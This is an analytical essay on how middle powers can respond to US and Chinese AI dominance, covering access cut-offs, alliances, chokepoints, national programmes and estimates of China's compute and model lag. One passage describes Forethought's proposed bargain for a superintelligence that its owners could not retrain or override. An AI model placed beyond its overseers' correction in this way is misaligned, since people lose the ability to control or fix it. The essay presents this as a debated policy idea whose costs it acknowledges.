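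In June 2026 these countries learned how much they depend on Washington. Anthropic had just opened Mythos to institutions in fifteen partner countries (Winter-Levy et al., *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, 2026). Less than two weeks later, on 12 June, the US government ordered it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, the more limited public version. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered the company's own foreign employees and gave no detailed explanation of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone (The Free Press Journal, *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*). Washington lifted the order on 30 June.

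### Building a frontier model

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that Washington had not seriously considered what the order would do to its allies. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) sets out the best case for building a rival model. A country has to own a frontier system, whatever the cost, if it believes that the best AI gives its owner a decisive economic and military advantage and that the US government may cut anyone off at short notice. Leicht has doubts about both premises but thinks the evidence for them is growing.

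No middle power could pay for this alone, so Leicht proposes a coalition. It would start with the European Union, Canada and Australia, and stay open to Britain, Japan and South Korea, which would probably prefer their own deals with Washington. He estimates that the project would need about three million Nvidia Blackwell chips and cost roughly $500 billion over four years. The rich democracies could afford that together. But the chips and the best coding agents are American, and the project's engineers would want those agents from the first day. Washington could withhold both, or offer one member data centres and exemptions in return for leaving. Leicht therefore wants members to commit most of their money, talent and infrastructure at the outset. He accepts that some readers will conclude from his plan that the idea is hopeless.

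Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, doubts that other countries can catch up with the United States and China. He writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's computing power in AI chip clusters, China had 15 percent, and all other countries together had the remaining 10 percent. If training still takes huge amounts of energy, chips and capital, and AI also starts to improve AI, Segal expects the gap to widen until middle powers can never close it.

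A coalition model some months behind the frontier would protect members if the United States cut off access to American models, but they can already download a Chinese model of about the same standard for free. The $500 billion would buy something new only if the project reached the frontier or Chinese laboratories stopped publishing their weights.

### Allying with a superpower

A country that cannot build a frontier model can ally with one that can. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, makes the best case for this. An ally gets the most advanced technology quickly without paying most of the cost of inventing it. This suits countries with serious security threats or few engineers. Chatham House considers the UAE a valued partner of the United States rather than a vassal, because it had money, energy and a useful location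 to bargain with.

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, which expects the superpowers to race for superintelligence, calls the same choice the Vassal's Wager. The ally bets its national security on events it can't control, and the bet pays only if all of these happen:

- The patron reaches overwhelming AI capabilities before its rival.
- It keeps control of the AI it has built.
- It avoids a war with its rivals on the way.
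- It then respects its ally's sovereignty, although the ally would have no way to make it do so.

If each condition had a 70 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all four holding would be 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent.

A runaway AI or a war between superpowers would hurt neutral countries as well as allies, so that low figure does not show that allying is a mistake. It is fairer to compare the two choices only in cases where one superpower wins safely. Let p be the chance that the winner is the patron, g the extra benefit of having been its ally, and h the extra harm of having backed the loser. Allying beats neutrality when pg > (1 − p)h. If p is 0.7, g has to be more than about 43 percent of h. But g might be close to zero, because a country with superintelligence would no longer need allies. An ally also gives up most of its freedom to oppose the race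 while it is under way.

Dependence can harm a country long before superintelligence. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) describes Ukrainian sea drones that lost their connection on the way to Russian ships in 2022 because Elon Musk had decided not to activate his company's Starlink satellite service in the area. In Gupta's view, the choices open to middle powers can change how dependent they are but cannot end their dependence.

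### Holding something others need

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC is the largest contract chipmaker. A country with such a company can threaten to withhold its products if it is denied access to the best AI models. Winter-Levy and colleagues think such chokepoints are worth having in almost every future. They classify futures by the speed of AI progress and by the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and cheap alternatives. Chokepoints matter most in their "Chokepoint World", where progress is fast and the premium is large, because the United States then has a reason and the means to keep its best models to itself.

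*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* accepts that Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay a superpower's AI programme, but expects the superpowers to build their own supply chains within a handful of years. The paper also expects very rapid progress once AI does AI research. If the decisive period lasted only a year or two, the three countries' leverage would last long enough to work, even though it was temporary. A stronger objection is that a superpower might already have enough chips when that period began.

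Countries can also lose specialised companies to foreign buyers. Google bought the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million, which Chatham House now regards as a major strategic loss. It wants governments to have the power to block such sales.

### Pressing for limits

None of these strategies does much to prevent a loss of control over AI or a war between superpowers, either of which would harm every middle power. Limits on AI development could prevent both, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that self-interest could lead countries to accept them.

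The researchers who coined the term Vassal's Wager have designed an agreement that could start without a superpower's support. Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and stop buying AI services from them. If a non-member pursued more dangerous research, members would jointly raise the penalties, up to complete economic isolation. The agreement would take effect only when members accounted for at least 20 percent of both world output and world population, so that no member had to confront the United States or China alone. Each superpower might then fear that the other would join first.

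The population threshold would be hard to meet without India or several other large developing countries, because the European Union, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea together have less than a tenth of the world's people. The plan also depends on the same chokepoints as the previous strategy, and a country can't easily promise the United States chips in return for access while threatening to withhold them unless the United States stops. Nuclear threats would be a poor substitute, because a government could not say exactly which research would trigger an attack and could not carry out the threat gradually.

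### Forethought's plan

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, expects American companies to build superintelligence and thinks the United States could end up producing, say, 99 percent of world output. But it thinks middle powers can do more than hope for good treatment. It argues that the United States needs their help to beat China, so they can insist on something in return. Its plan is for democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan, and it advises them not to build their own frontier models.

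In the first stage, countries outside the two leaders would secure access to frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces. They could host American companies' data centres in return for guarantees, buy large stakes in the companies, and use so much AI that cutting them off would be expensive. If the United States still refused, they would have to be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Much later, they might demand kill switches that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access once it no longer needed their chips.

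Forethought also recommends that these countries build up factories, robots, batteries and chip plants, because AI needs these to act on the physical world. It says those with nuclear weapons should keep the ability to retaliate after an attack, mainly because it strengthens their position in later talks.

The second stage is a bargain over how superintelligence will behave. If the United States seemed about to dominate the world, middle powers would ask it to slow down and to build a superintelligence that refuses to help any government overpower them. The United States could still become as rich as it liked. But its promise would be binding only if it could not retrain the system, build a stronger one or bomb the data centres. Forethought admits that this means permanently handing military and political power to AI, which Americans might consider insane. The arrangement would also be very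 hard to verify, since inspectors would in effect have to predict whether the AI or its owners would win a civil war.

Success at either stage would be enough. Forethought wants middle powers to start applying pressure now, because their leverage will shrink as the United States pulls ahead. They could begin by asking for military AI that obeys international law, which seems far more achievable than the full bargain.

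The first stage depends mostly on the threat to turn to China, which works only while Chinese models are good. The threat would be rather weak in Anthropic's preferred scenario for 2028, where American models are one to two years ahead, and much stronger in the scenario it fears, where cheap Chinese models are close behind. So a middle power that helps the United States pull away from China, as Forethought advises, also weakens its own best argument for access. Kill switches have a different problem, because they would create the weakness that Frelinger and Mueller want American data centres to remove.

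### The case for sovereign AI

Chatham House defines sovereign AI as a country's ability to influence, develop and use AI in line with its own interests. It concludes that most countries cannot achieve complete technological independence. They can still control some of what they depend on. One reason to try is the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that lets American authorities make American companies hand over data even when it is stored abroad.

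Chatham House recommends sharing and hedging as well as specialising and aligning. Countries that share would pool their money and bargain together, as European countries did when they formed Airbus to compete with the big aircraft makers. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers can preserve some freedom of choice by acting together, though none can match the leaders alone. Countries that hedge use a mix of suppliers. Japan, for example, relies on Nvidia and American cloud companies but invests in Japanese-language models for its government services. Open-weight models make hedging easier, since a country can adapt several of them to its own needs. But making American, Chinese and domestic systems work together takes skilled engineers, and all the suppliers may become suspicious. Chatham House therefore recommends real independence only in areas such as defence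 and essential infrastructure.

### Three programmes

The UAE has chosen to ally with the United States. Its ambassador in Washington said in May that it was "all in on American tech" and was not hedging (Khaleej Times, *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE*, 2026). The country plans a campus near Abu Dhabi that could draw up to 5 gigawatts of power. The Emirati company G42 is building the first gigawatt with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The UAE's AI minister says the Stargate UAE data centre will cost more than $30bn, and the country also has its own models, including Jais and K2 Think (Cabral, *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*, 2026).

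The first 200 megawatts of the UAE's AI campus were due this year, and everything after the first gigawatt was still only planned in October, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). The first gigawatt would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centres do now. State-backed companies can plan the power stations and the demand together, which lets the UAE build faster than the United States. But in March, Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the country, and in September, Reuters reported that the UAE was splitting the campus into smaller sites, some of them underground. Splitting the campus costs more and may slow large training runs.

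South Korea is trying to build its own models. In June 2025 it started a competition among Korean companies to reach about 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models. Three teams remain, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). They share about 1,000 chips for the second half of 2026. Officials told reporters in August that renting these chips for six months would cost about 120 billion won, or $90 million (transcript in An Se-jun, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*).

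Ryu Je-myung, a vice science minister, said the gap with the frontier had widened since Mythos appeared in April, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks*. He also said the competition had helped a Korean model reach third place globally in rankings by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The government now plans a separate frontier programme worth 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion). *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that 3.9 trillion won of this would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, and that companies would have to match the state's investment. The programme should start in early 2027 if the National Assembly approves the money. In The Korea Times' *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026), Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University warns that a successful frontier model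 could leave the competition's winners without users.

South Korea's budget is less than 1 percent of Leicht's estimate for a frontier project. The UAE's estimate of $30 billion for 5 gigawatts probably leaves out most of the hardware. At the Korean price, that sum would buy about 100,000 chips with their supporting equipment, far too few to use 5 gigawatts.

The European Union is planning shared computing facilities. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", large data centres where companies, universities and governments could train and run models. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* reports up to €10 billion of public money and a hoped-for €20 billion from investors. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, notes that only about €1 billion is committed.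 That matches the EU's grants for the first building phase of €100 million each for four projects and €200 million each for three. A second phase would bring the EU's share to €5 billion, and ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* says that member states have to contribute the same amount.

Construction should start in 2027, and the sites have up to 18 months after contracts are signed to begin work. The plan pays for computing time, not a particular model. Chatham House mentions France's Mistral as a national champion that could benefit from joint European efforts, but it does not expect the EU to lead at the frontier.

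| | UAE | South Korea | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the chips | G42 and its partners, most of them American | The government, for the competition; ownership in the new programme is undecided | The winning consortia, which sell computing time to public bodies |
| Who could cut off supply | Washington; Iran could destroy what is already there | Washington | Washington; AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm have signed only letters of intent |
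| What it could withhold in return | Energy, sites and investment | Memory chips | ASML's machines |
| What would remain after a cut-off | Jais, K2 Think and whatever chips it could still run | The Korean models and the state's existing chips | 19 smaller "AI Factories" and European models |

All three programmes depend on American chip designs, and a war over Taiwan would interrupt their chip supplies. South Korea and the EU have more to bargain with than the UAE, because American chip companies would struggle to replace Korean and European products. But the EU can use ASML as leverage only if the Dutch government agrees, and neither South Korea nor the EU has made its industrial position part of its compute programme.

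### Where the profits go

Forethought's hopes for the first stage rest on the claim that AI creates value only in combination with other things, such as factories, brands, expert knowledge and contacts with suppliers, most of which are outside the United States. Companies that sell a general-purpose technology have often kept only a small part of its value to their customers, and competition between several AI companies with similar products would push prices down.

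Suppose that a fraction f of the value AI creates arises outside the United States, that American model owners keep a fraction s of it, and that foreign access continues with probability a. The rest of the world can then expect a share of

a × f × (1 − s).

These numbers are invented, but they show how much the rest of the world's share depends on both a and s. If f is 0.7, s is 0.2 and a is 0.9, that share is about half. It drops to 19 percent if s rises to 0.7, and to 17 percent if s stays at 0.2 but a falls to 0.3. A country gains little unless it can both buy the models and keep much of the profit from using them.

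Current prices support Forethought's view. Three American companies compete for the same customers, and Chinese models undercut them on price. If this continues, *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) is probably right that middle powers should compete on how well they fit frontier AI into their economies and governments.

Prices for ordinary work are a weaker guide to the models that matter most, though. A model that finds new materials or new weapons may have no close substitute, and its owner could charge a high price for it or keep the discoveries. Some of the complements could also lose their value. If European manufacturers teach an American model what their engineers know, the model's owner can sell that knowledge to their competitors. Caffarra (2026) argues in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* that betting Europe's industry on American laboratories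 would lead to further capture. A chemical plant is harder to copy than a chemist's knowledge, so countries with factories are probably in a better position than countries that mostly sell expertise. But *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* warns that a middle power would lose diplomatic leverage if foreign companies automated large parts of its economy, and this could happen even while its people were getting richer.

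### Whether access can be withdrawn

The June order showed that access to a model can end in an evening. It was a mild test in some ways, because it lasted less than three weeks, left Anthropic's other models available, and affected American users as much as foreign ones. The Atlantic Council's *When the plug gets pulled* adds that few institutions relied on the two models it cut off, since Fable had been public for barely a week.

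The way access came back is less reassuring. Anthropic disputed the order and had strong commercial reasons to restore service, but it still had to comply. According to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), the Commerce Department lifted the ban after the company agreed to detect and address security risks. That explanation does not mention protests from abroad. About 100 American organisations got Mythos back first, while foreign partners waited. This counts against Forethought's hope that data centre contracts and heavy use will keep access open, because both rely on giving AI companies a reason to resist Washington. Contracts and heavy use could have more effect in a dispute that lasted for months.

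The Atlantic Council compares the order with American export controls on strong encryption in the 1990s, which left foreign customers with deliberately weakened products. Those controls failed because open-source alternatives made them hard to enforce, European countries acted together, and American companies wanted the sales. Open-weight models could now play the same role as open-source encryption, but they are much harder to build. A few programmers could write good encryption software from published mathematics, whereas a frontier model takes a vast number of chips, which the United States also controls.

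If a middle power is cut off from American AI, the damage depends on how much worse its fallback is. As long as the best open-weight models are only months behind, a country with its own data centres could use them to keep its hospitals and tax offices running, though it might not be able to defend its networks against an attacker with the newest American model. Its existing chips would keep working for some years. Renting capacity from an American cloud company gives no such protection, so the Korean and European programmes have good reason to buy hardware even if they never produce a leading model. The open-weight models come mostly from Chinese laboratories, and no middle power can make those laboratories keep publishing.

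## How far computing power holds other countries back

How useful Chinese open-weight models remain as a fallback depends partly on how many chips Chinese laboratories can get. These laboratories have perhaps a sixteenth as much compute as the leading American ones, yet their models are only six or seven months behind. Forecasts of the lag depend on how forecasters explain why it is so small, because some of the explanations may soon stop applying.

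### What the chips are for

The most familiar use of compute is the training run that produces a finished model. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) calculates that the compute in a frontier run has grown by an average of 4.2 times a year since 2018, so a laboratory whose chip supply only doubles each year is falling behind.

Before a big training run, researchers have to test ideas on smaller models to find out which ones work. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, finds that AI laboratories use most of their compute for such experiments. Even MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese start-ups that together spent less than a tenth of what Anthropic spent on compute in 2025, put much more into experiments than into final runs. Good researchers are better at guessing which experiments to skip, but they still need a lot of chips to learn whether a method works at scale.

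Laboratories also need compute to answer users' requests. A company that is short of chips may build a strong model and then have to ration access to it, losing revenue that would have paid for more chips. Serving capacity also limits how many copies of an AI agent a country can run at once. The blogger scaling01 (2026) points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that in an all-out race or a war, two countries with equally good models would still be unequal if one had a million new chips and the other had only older ones.

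RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a country's whole AI ecosystem more than any single training run. A company can usually gather enough chips for one run by diverting them from experiments and from serving customers. A chip shortage therefore probably shows least in the test scores of a country's best model.

### Counting the chips

Estimates of the American advantage run from about 3 times to about 50, mostly because analysts count different things.

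Some estimates compare chip production. In December 2025, CFR estimated that Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips, would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic repeats these numbers as a forecast, but they come from CFR's aggressive case, in which Huawei makes two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. With half as many chips, Huawei would produce under 3 percent as much as Nvidia in 2026 and 1 percent in 2027. Epoch AI has since estimated that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips this year and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much more powerful, so Huawei's would provide just under 4 percent as much computing power, equivalent to 880,000 of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips against 23 million.

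American chip suppliers include Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Huawei will produce 1 to 2 percent as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. 80,000 Hours says the United States makes about 50 times as much as China, which is roughly the same ratio.

Chinese laboratories also use foreign chips, so production ratios overstate their handicap. ChinaTalk cites another IFP estimate that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. This ratio is the most useful for predicting which models each side can build. Anthropic's elevenfold figure is smaller even though it assumes tighter controls, presumably because it covers China's whole AI sector and not just the leading laboratories.

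CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimates 14.3 million chips in the United States and 4.6 million in China at the end of 2025, without adjusting for quality. Chinese executives have spoken of a gap of 10 to 100 times, a range too wide to help choose between the other estimates.

Chinese official statistics offer a rough check. According to the state newspaper Global Times, China's "intelligent computing power" reached 2,592 exaflops in September, 146 percent more than a year earlier. An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second. An H100 does about a thousandth of an exaflop in 16-bit arithmetic, so if officials are counting 16-bit operations, the total equals some 2.6 million H100s, or about a ninth of what Nvidia will produce in 2026. Deng (2026) reports in *China, long seen as the world's factory, is now building AI* that the city of Beijing had 82 exaflops in the middle of the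 year. On the same assumption, that is less than a third of the capacity CFR gives for a single American data centre, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, in late 2025.

Chan blames China's shortage of computing power on a lack of capital as well as on export controls. CFR found that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours, so many of them could not have afforded as many chips as their American rivals even without export controls.

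### How many months behind

Epoch AI has done the most thorough work on how far Chinese AI models lag behind American ones. Its Capabilities Index uses a statistical model to estimate both the difficulty of each test and the ability of each AI model, so Epoch can compare AI models that have not taken the same tests. Epoch finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Recent comparisons are close to that average. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch report that puts Zhipu's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5.

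Other estimates of the lag are shorter. Epoch AI itself finds that open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, have been only four months behind closed ones since January 2026. *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* explains that Epoch considers an open model to have caught up once the older closed model is no longer significantly better. A stricter test, based on the models' best-estimate scores, would give a lag of six months. According to NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag of leading Chinese open-weight models at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

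The choice of tests affects the measured gap even more. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, scaling01 found it about one and a half months behind on Artificial Analysis's index and about five months behind on Epoch's. Agent tasks and short coding problems, which Chinese laboratories do well at, make up 58 percent of the first index. Moonshot published results on 35 tests that it chose itself, none covering hacking or biology. A joint American and British government assessment put K3 closer to six months behind in hacking, according to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* explains that many AI companies, not only Chinese ones, buy training data for the tests on which they are behind. Popular tests therefore probably make followers look closer to the leaders than they are.

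Epoch's use of public release dates introduces another error, because American companies often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds two months to the lag for this reason, which would make it about nine months.

The estimate of "up to nine months" that Tom's Hardware published in November 2026 is a projection of how far the gap between Chinese and American models could grow if American companies succeed in stopping distillation. It starts from a September estimate of three to six months by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. The lag can be measured backward (how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now) or forward (how long Chinese models will need to match today's best American model). Most published figures are backward measures. For a forward measure, scaling01 expected Chinese models to match Claude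 Mythos Preview roughly nine to eleven months after its release.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index seems to contradict the evidence above. It found that China had almost closed the gap with the United States, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) contrasted that finding with David Sacks's estimate of six to nine months. Both could be right because, as Tech Jack Solutions notes, Stanford measures the gap in test scores rather than in time. Pantheon Insights puts the difference in March 2026 at 2.7 percentage points. That would be a lag of almost seven months on an old test where the best score rises by 0.4 points a month, but less than one month on a new test where it rises by 3 points a month.

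Score gaps can also change quickly. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that the gap had reached a record low of around 3 percent. A month later, Tom's Hardware reported that the best American model scored 65 points on Artificial Analysis's index and the best Chinese one 47, after Artificial Analysis had changed its tests and Anthropic had released a new model. A lag in months is less sensitive to such changes, so it is the better measure of how long a lead lasts.

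### From compute to months

To illustrate with round numbers, suppose that a leader has 16 times as much compute as a follower, that both know the same methods, and that better methods halve the compute needed for any given capability every six months. Six months ago, the leader's compute could do only half as much as it can now. Since 16 is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, the leader was where the follower is today four halvings ago, so the follower is 24 months behind.

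That assumes the leader has had the same number of chips throughout. If its compute has also grown fourfold a year, then a year ago it had a quarter of today's compute, and methods that made each chip worth a quarter as much. A quarter of a quarter is a sixteenth, so the lag is only 12 months. In general, if the leader has R times the follower's compute, methods improve e-fold a year and the leader's compute grows g-fold a year,

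lag in years = log R / (log e + log g).

| Leader's advantage in compute | Lag if only methods improve | Lag if the leader's compute also grows fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 14 months | 7 months |
| 11 times | 21 months | 10 months |
| 16 times | 24 months | 12 months |
| 50 times | 34 months | 17 months |
| 300 times | 49 months | 25 months |

When the frontier advances faster, the same gap between follower and frontier amounts to fewer months, though the follower is no better off. If the follower's compute also grows fourfold a year, the lag stays at 12 months, but if it doesn't grow at all, the lag lengthens by six months every year. The measured lag has been fairly stable, and Epoch's explanation is that the compute gap probably hasn't changed much either.

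The formula becomes unreliable in the bottom row, because it assumes that both sides know the same methods. South Korea's planned 10,000 chips are a three-hundredth of what Leicht thinks a frontier project would need, and at that ratio the formula gives a lag of only about two years. But a laboratory that small could not run the experiments needed to keep up with new methods.

Researchers also disagree about e. If the compute needed to match an existing capability halves every six months, efficiency improves fourfold a year. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests that the improvement might be sixtyfold. One critic in the discussion thinks that is too high but that threefold is too low. With a 16-fold shortfall in compute and fourfold yearly growth, the lag is 13 months if efficiency improves threefold a year and six months if it improves sixtyfold. IFP's own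 estimate, based on how capabilities have scaled with compute in the past, is about 13 months.

If e were 60, the shortage of chips alone would account for the lag that Epoch observes, and China's strong performance would need no further explanation. But the high estimates of e are based partly on models that match the test results of models trained with much more compute. Some of the models trained with less compute learned from those trained with more, so the high estimates may already include the effect of distillation.

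### Why the observed lag is shorter

Under the middle assumptions, relying on domestic chip production alone would leave China with a 50-fold shortfall in computing power and put it 17 months behind. Foreign chips cut the shortfall to 16-fold and the lag to 12 months. The observed lag of seven months corresponds to only a five-fold shortfall, so something else must be having the same effect as about tripling China's supply of chips.

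Foreign chips are the better documented part of China's AI compute. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of that compute by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some legally, including, this year, more than a million Nvidia graphics cards made for games and design work. Smugglers bring in others. The biggest channel is renting chips abroad, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. According to CFR, the White House said Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand.

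Even the chips that count as Chinese have foreign parts. TSMC made nearly three million of the processor dies for Huawei's chips in 2023 and 2024, in breach of the controls. Huawei also depends on high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that keep an AI processor supplied with data. Chinese factories can make enough of it for only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year. Huawei fitted about half of the 1.5 million with slower memory, and most of the rest with foreign memory from a stockpile that Epoch expects to run out in 2026.

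Distillation probably explains most of the remaining difference, but the evidence is thin. American companies now use more than half their compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* explains that a Chinese company can skip much of this computation by training on the finished model's answers. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. CNAS (2026) adds that once one Chinese developer succeeds, others can distil from its model.

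IFP estimates that distillation makes up about six and a half months of the 13-month lag, which 80,000 Hours compares to having four times as many chips. This matches the formula, in which halving the lag means replacing the ratio of 16 with its square root, 4. Epoch guesses that distillation reduces the compute a laboratory needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The gains are smaller for smaller copying models, and far larger on some tests than on others.

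Beren (2026) disagrees, arguing in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that training on a stronger model's output gives reasoning a good start but is far from the main reason for Chinese progress. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert is also cautious in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, because most distillation is routine data cleaning and nobody outside the laboratories knows how much they use. IFP's number comes largely from experiments like DeepSeek's, in which the teacher model's developer controlled everything, so it could easily be too high for companies that have to collect answers from a rival's model.

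Published research helps followers too. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several laboratories built similar models within months, some with several times less compute. But a laboratory that learns a method on the day of release still needs months to train a model with it.

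Chinese laboratories have also designed unusually efficient models. Chan describes DeepSeek Sparse Attention, also adopted by Zhipu, which reduces the computation needed to relate each word to the rest of a long text. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, says that a redesign made its new M4 model 55 times as efficient as two months earlier. But he gave M4 only 50 points out of 100 and blamed the lack of computing power. Efficient designs probably do little to close the gap, because Chinese laboratories publish most of them and American companies can use them on 16 times as many chips.

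### Tighter controls

The United States banned sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's A100 in October 2022, and of high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. RAND thinks these controls have slowed China substantially, even though officials repeatedly took months to close gaps they had been warned about. But in January 2026 Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200. CFR had calculated that three million of these chips would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could produce domestically in a year until 2028 or 2029. Beijing, however, told its AI companies to hold off buying them, to protect Chinese chipmakers.

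Enforcement seems to work where governments try it. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began to require export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent, according to 80,000 Hours. This made renting computing power more important to Chinese companies, and a new American rule addressed the practice on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule's strictness depends on how many licences the government grants.

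Early signs suggest that the rule matters. Tom's Hardware relays reports that Zhipu has delayed releases for lack of chips and that Asian data centres now have spare capacity. *The Business Times* cites unnamed sources as saying that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all foreign compute. A move from six months to 12 between releases would make a laboratory's newest model three months older on average, and any loss of quality would add to the setback. In the worked example, a follower that lost two-thirds of its compute would fall almost five months further behind. That is close to a worst case, because the rule doesn't affect chips already in China.

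American companies have tightened their defences against distillation. Anthropic says its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk thinks coding skills will stay easy to copy, because customers have to see what a coding agent does on their own machines. If IFP is right about distillation, the lag should grow towards 13 months during 2027, and if Beren is right it should hardly change. But the rental rule arrived at almost the same time as the tighter defences, so we won't be able to tell from a longer lag which of the two caused it.

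Some Chinese companies might welcome an end to distillation. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI researchers from distilling other companies' models. One reason he gave was that copying can narrow the gap with rivals but makes it hard to overtake them (AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, quoting Chinese press reports).

### Models trained on Chinese chips

Chinese laboratories can now train large models without American hardware. In early December China Telecom released a model with 285 billion parameters, trained entirely on 8,192 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, after livestreaming the work for three days. The delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat-2.0 on 50,000 Chinese chips in June. Global Times, which reports both, has an interest in showing that export controls have failed, but the models exist, and a few years ago many people doubted that training them on Chinese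 chips was practical.

Training runs on Chinese chips are still small. DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C performs about 60 percent as well as an H100, so China Telecom's cluster is worth about 4,900 H100s, less than 2 percent of Colossus. Kimi K3, which Moonshot reportedly trained on American chips, has ten times as many parameters. The runs on Chinese chips show that the country's chips and software work, and that a complete cut-off would not stop Chinese AI. They do not show that China has enough chips to stay within seven months of the frontier.

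Chinese chips may be more useful for serving users than for training models. DeepSeek has published software for running its models on Huawei's chips, and reports that each chip brings in about 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at off-peak prices. Serving customers on Huawei chips frees a company's American chips for training.

Memory will limit how fast Huawei's output grows. Epoch estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output would stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Nvidia's advantage in usable memory should fall from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, but by then Nvidia will also get nine times as much computing as Huawei out of each gigabyte, up from nearly three. Together, these give Nvidia about a hundredfold advantage in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories made for it that year, it would reach only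 about 11 percent of Nvidia's output. Huawei's main hope for better chips is to stack layers of circuits, and the first AI chip built that way is due in 2030.

Electricity is a smaller factor. CFR judges that China equals or surpasses the United States in generating it, which helps Huawei because the company makes up for weak chips by linking more of them. One of its systems joins 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's. Cheap power makes such systems affordable to run, but it doesn't help anyone make memory. Electricity would matter more if American companies had to leave chips idle while waiting for power stations.

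China could also shorten the lag without any new chips by concentrating more of its existing ones in a single laboratory. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, a companion to *AI 2027*, pointed out that Google had about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1 percent, while China as a whole had 15 percent. In its worked example, a laboratory that quadrupled its compute this way would gain six months. The United States could respond by merging its own projects. China would also have to take the chips from other users, most likely the factories, hospitals and small companies that AI Plus is supposed to reach.

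## How far talent makes up the difference

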